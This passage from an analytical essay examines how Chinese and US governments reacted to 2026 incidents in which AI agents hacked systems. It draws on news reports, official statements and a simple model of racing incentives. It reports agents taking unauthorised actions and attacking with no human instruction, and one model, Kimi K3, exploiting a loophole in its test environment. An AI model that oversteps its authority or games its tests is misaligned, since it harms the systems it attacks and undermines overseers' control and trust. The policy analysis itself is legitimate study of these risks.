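The first reaction in Chinese state media was closer to satisfaction than to fear. On 23 July *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack after American models refused. Experts quoted in the article took this as support for China's open approach to AI. By 3 August the tone was more serious in the state-run *Beijing Review*, where *Who's watching the machines?* (2026) calls agents that take unauthorised actions the most worrying development and says that nobody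 can ignore the gap in security rules any longer. According to ChinaTalk, the science ministry's newspaper pointed out on 29 August that no human had told the agents to attack, and asked how people could detect such behaviour in time.

Officials followed in September, when Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator told a press conference that recent incidents at several technology companies had highlighted the risk of advanced models getting out of control, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. The new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI was showing a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Wang's remarks are the most direct evidence that the incidents affected official thinking,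 because she cited them herself.

But other Chinese officials stressed different dangers. The Ministry of State Security, which runs China's spies, made its first public statement on AI on 13 September. Antena 3's *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, says the minister, Chen Yixin, warned about hostile forces using fake videos and automated trolls to spread political rumours. The statement also covered threats to China's cyber defences, sensitive data and armed forces, but it didn't mention human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down. Wang's own list of risks ended with "technological hegemony", by which she meant foreign export controls and misleading tests of other countries' models.

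Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that "warning shots" and the pace of AI development had made AI a higher priority in Beijing. But in his view, Chinese leaders still see AI as something like electricity or the car, which regulation can manage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that both powers were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, but that China fears "security" could become a tool for holding back its technology. Both experts' remarks appear in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*.

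In 2025, the Trump administration talked mostly about opportunity and winning. In September 2026, after the incidents, Trump still dismissed the risk of extinction. When reporters asked about the American laboratories' proposal for a coordinated slowdown, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He did not call the risks manageable or accept the idea of guardrails until November.

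The administration's actions changed more than the president's early statements did. The 29 September accord included a request that companies keep their models from hacking into systems, as had happened in July. The two governments' AI dialogue that month and their incident channel also suggest that each now saw AI agents as a security problem worth discussing.

On hacking by AI agents, the two governments moved in the same direction. But a break-in at a technology company is far less serious than a catastrophe that ruins both states, and no public statement from either government shows that its estimate of the risk of such a catastrophe has passed the switch point. The 2026 evidence supports Roussel and colleagues on the direction of Chinese official language, which their own sources hardly cover. For the American president, it supports them only if we count November and not September.

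The two governments may have drawn different lessons from the incidents. An official in Beijing could conclude that AI agents are dangerous, or only that American ones are. In the earlier example in which each state trusts its own AI, each put the risk at 5% if it won and 50% if its rival won. If the July attack raised China's estimate for American systems to 70%, its greater fear would make it keener to race. China would still gain 0.5 by racing alone, and if the United States was racing too, China's gain from joining in would rise from 2.75 to 3.55.

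Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", the Korea Times reports. Evidence about Chinese systems could correct this, because a warning from a Chinese laboratory is harder for Beijing to dismiss as an American problem or trick. The newspaper reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to an American security firm. It also reports that a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

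Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested another reason for the difference. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry American companies, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If he is right, Chinese developers will find the missing evidence as their systems catch up with American ones, and Chinese beliefs will move towards those of the worried Americans. The two countries would then agree about the danger just as they drew level, when each had the best chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. American laboratories could provide evidence sooner by sharing detailed records of their own failures, if the Chinese government trusted them and the American government allowed it.
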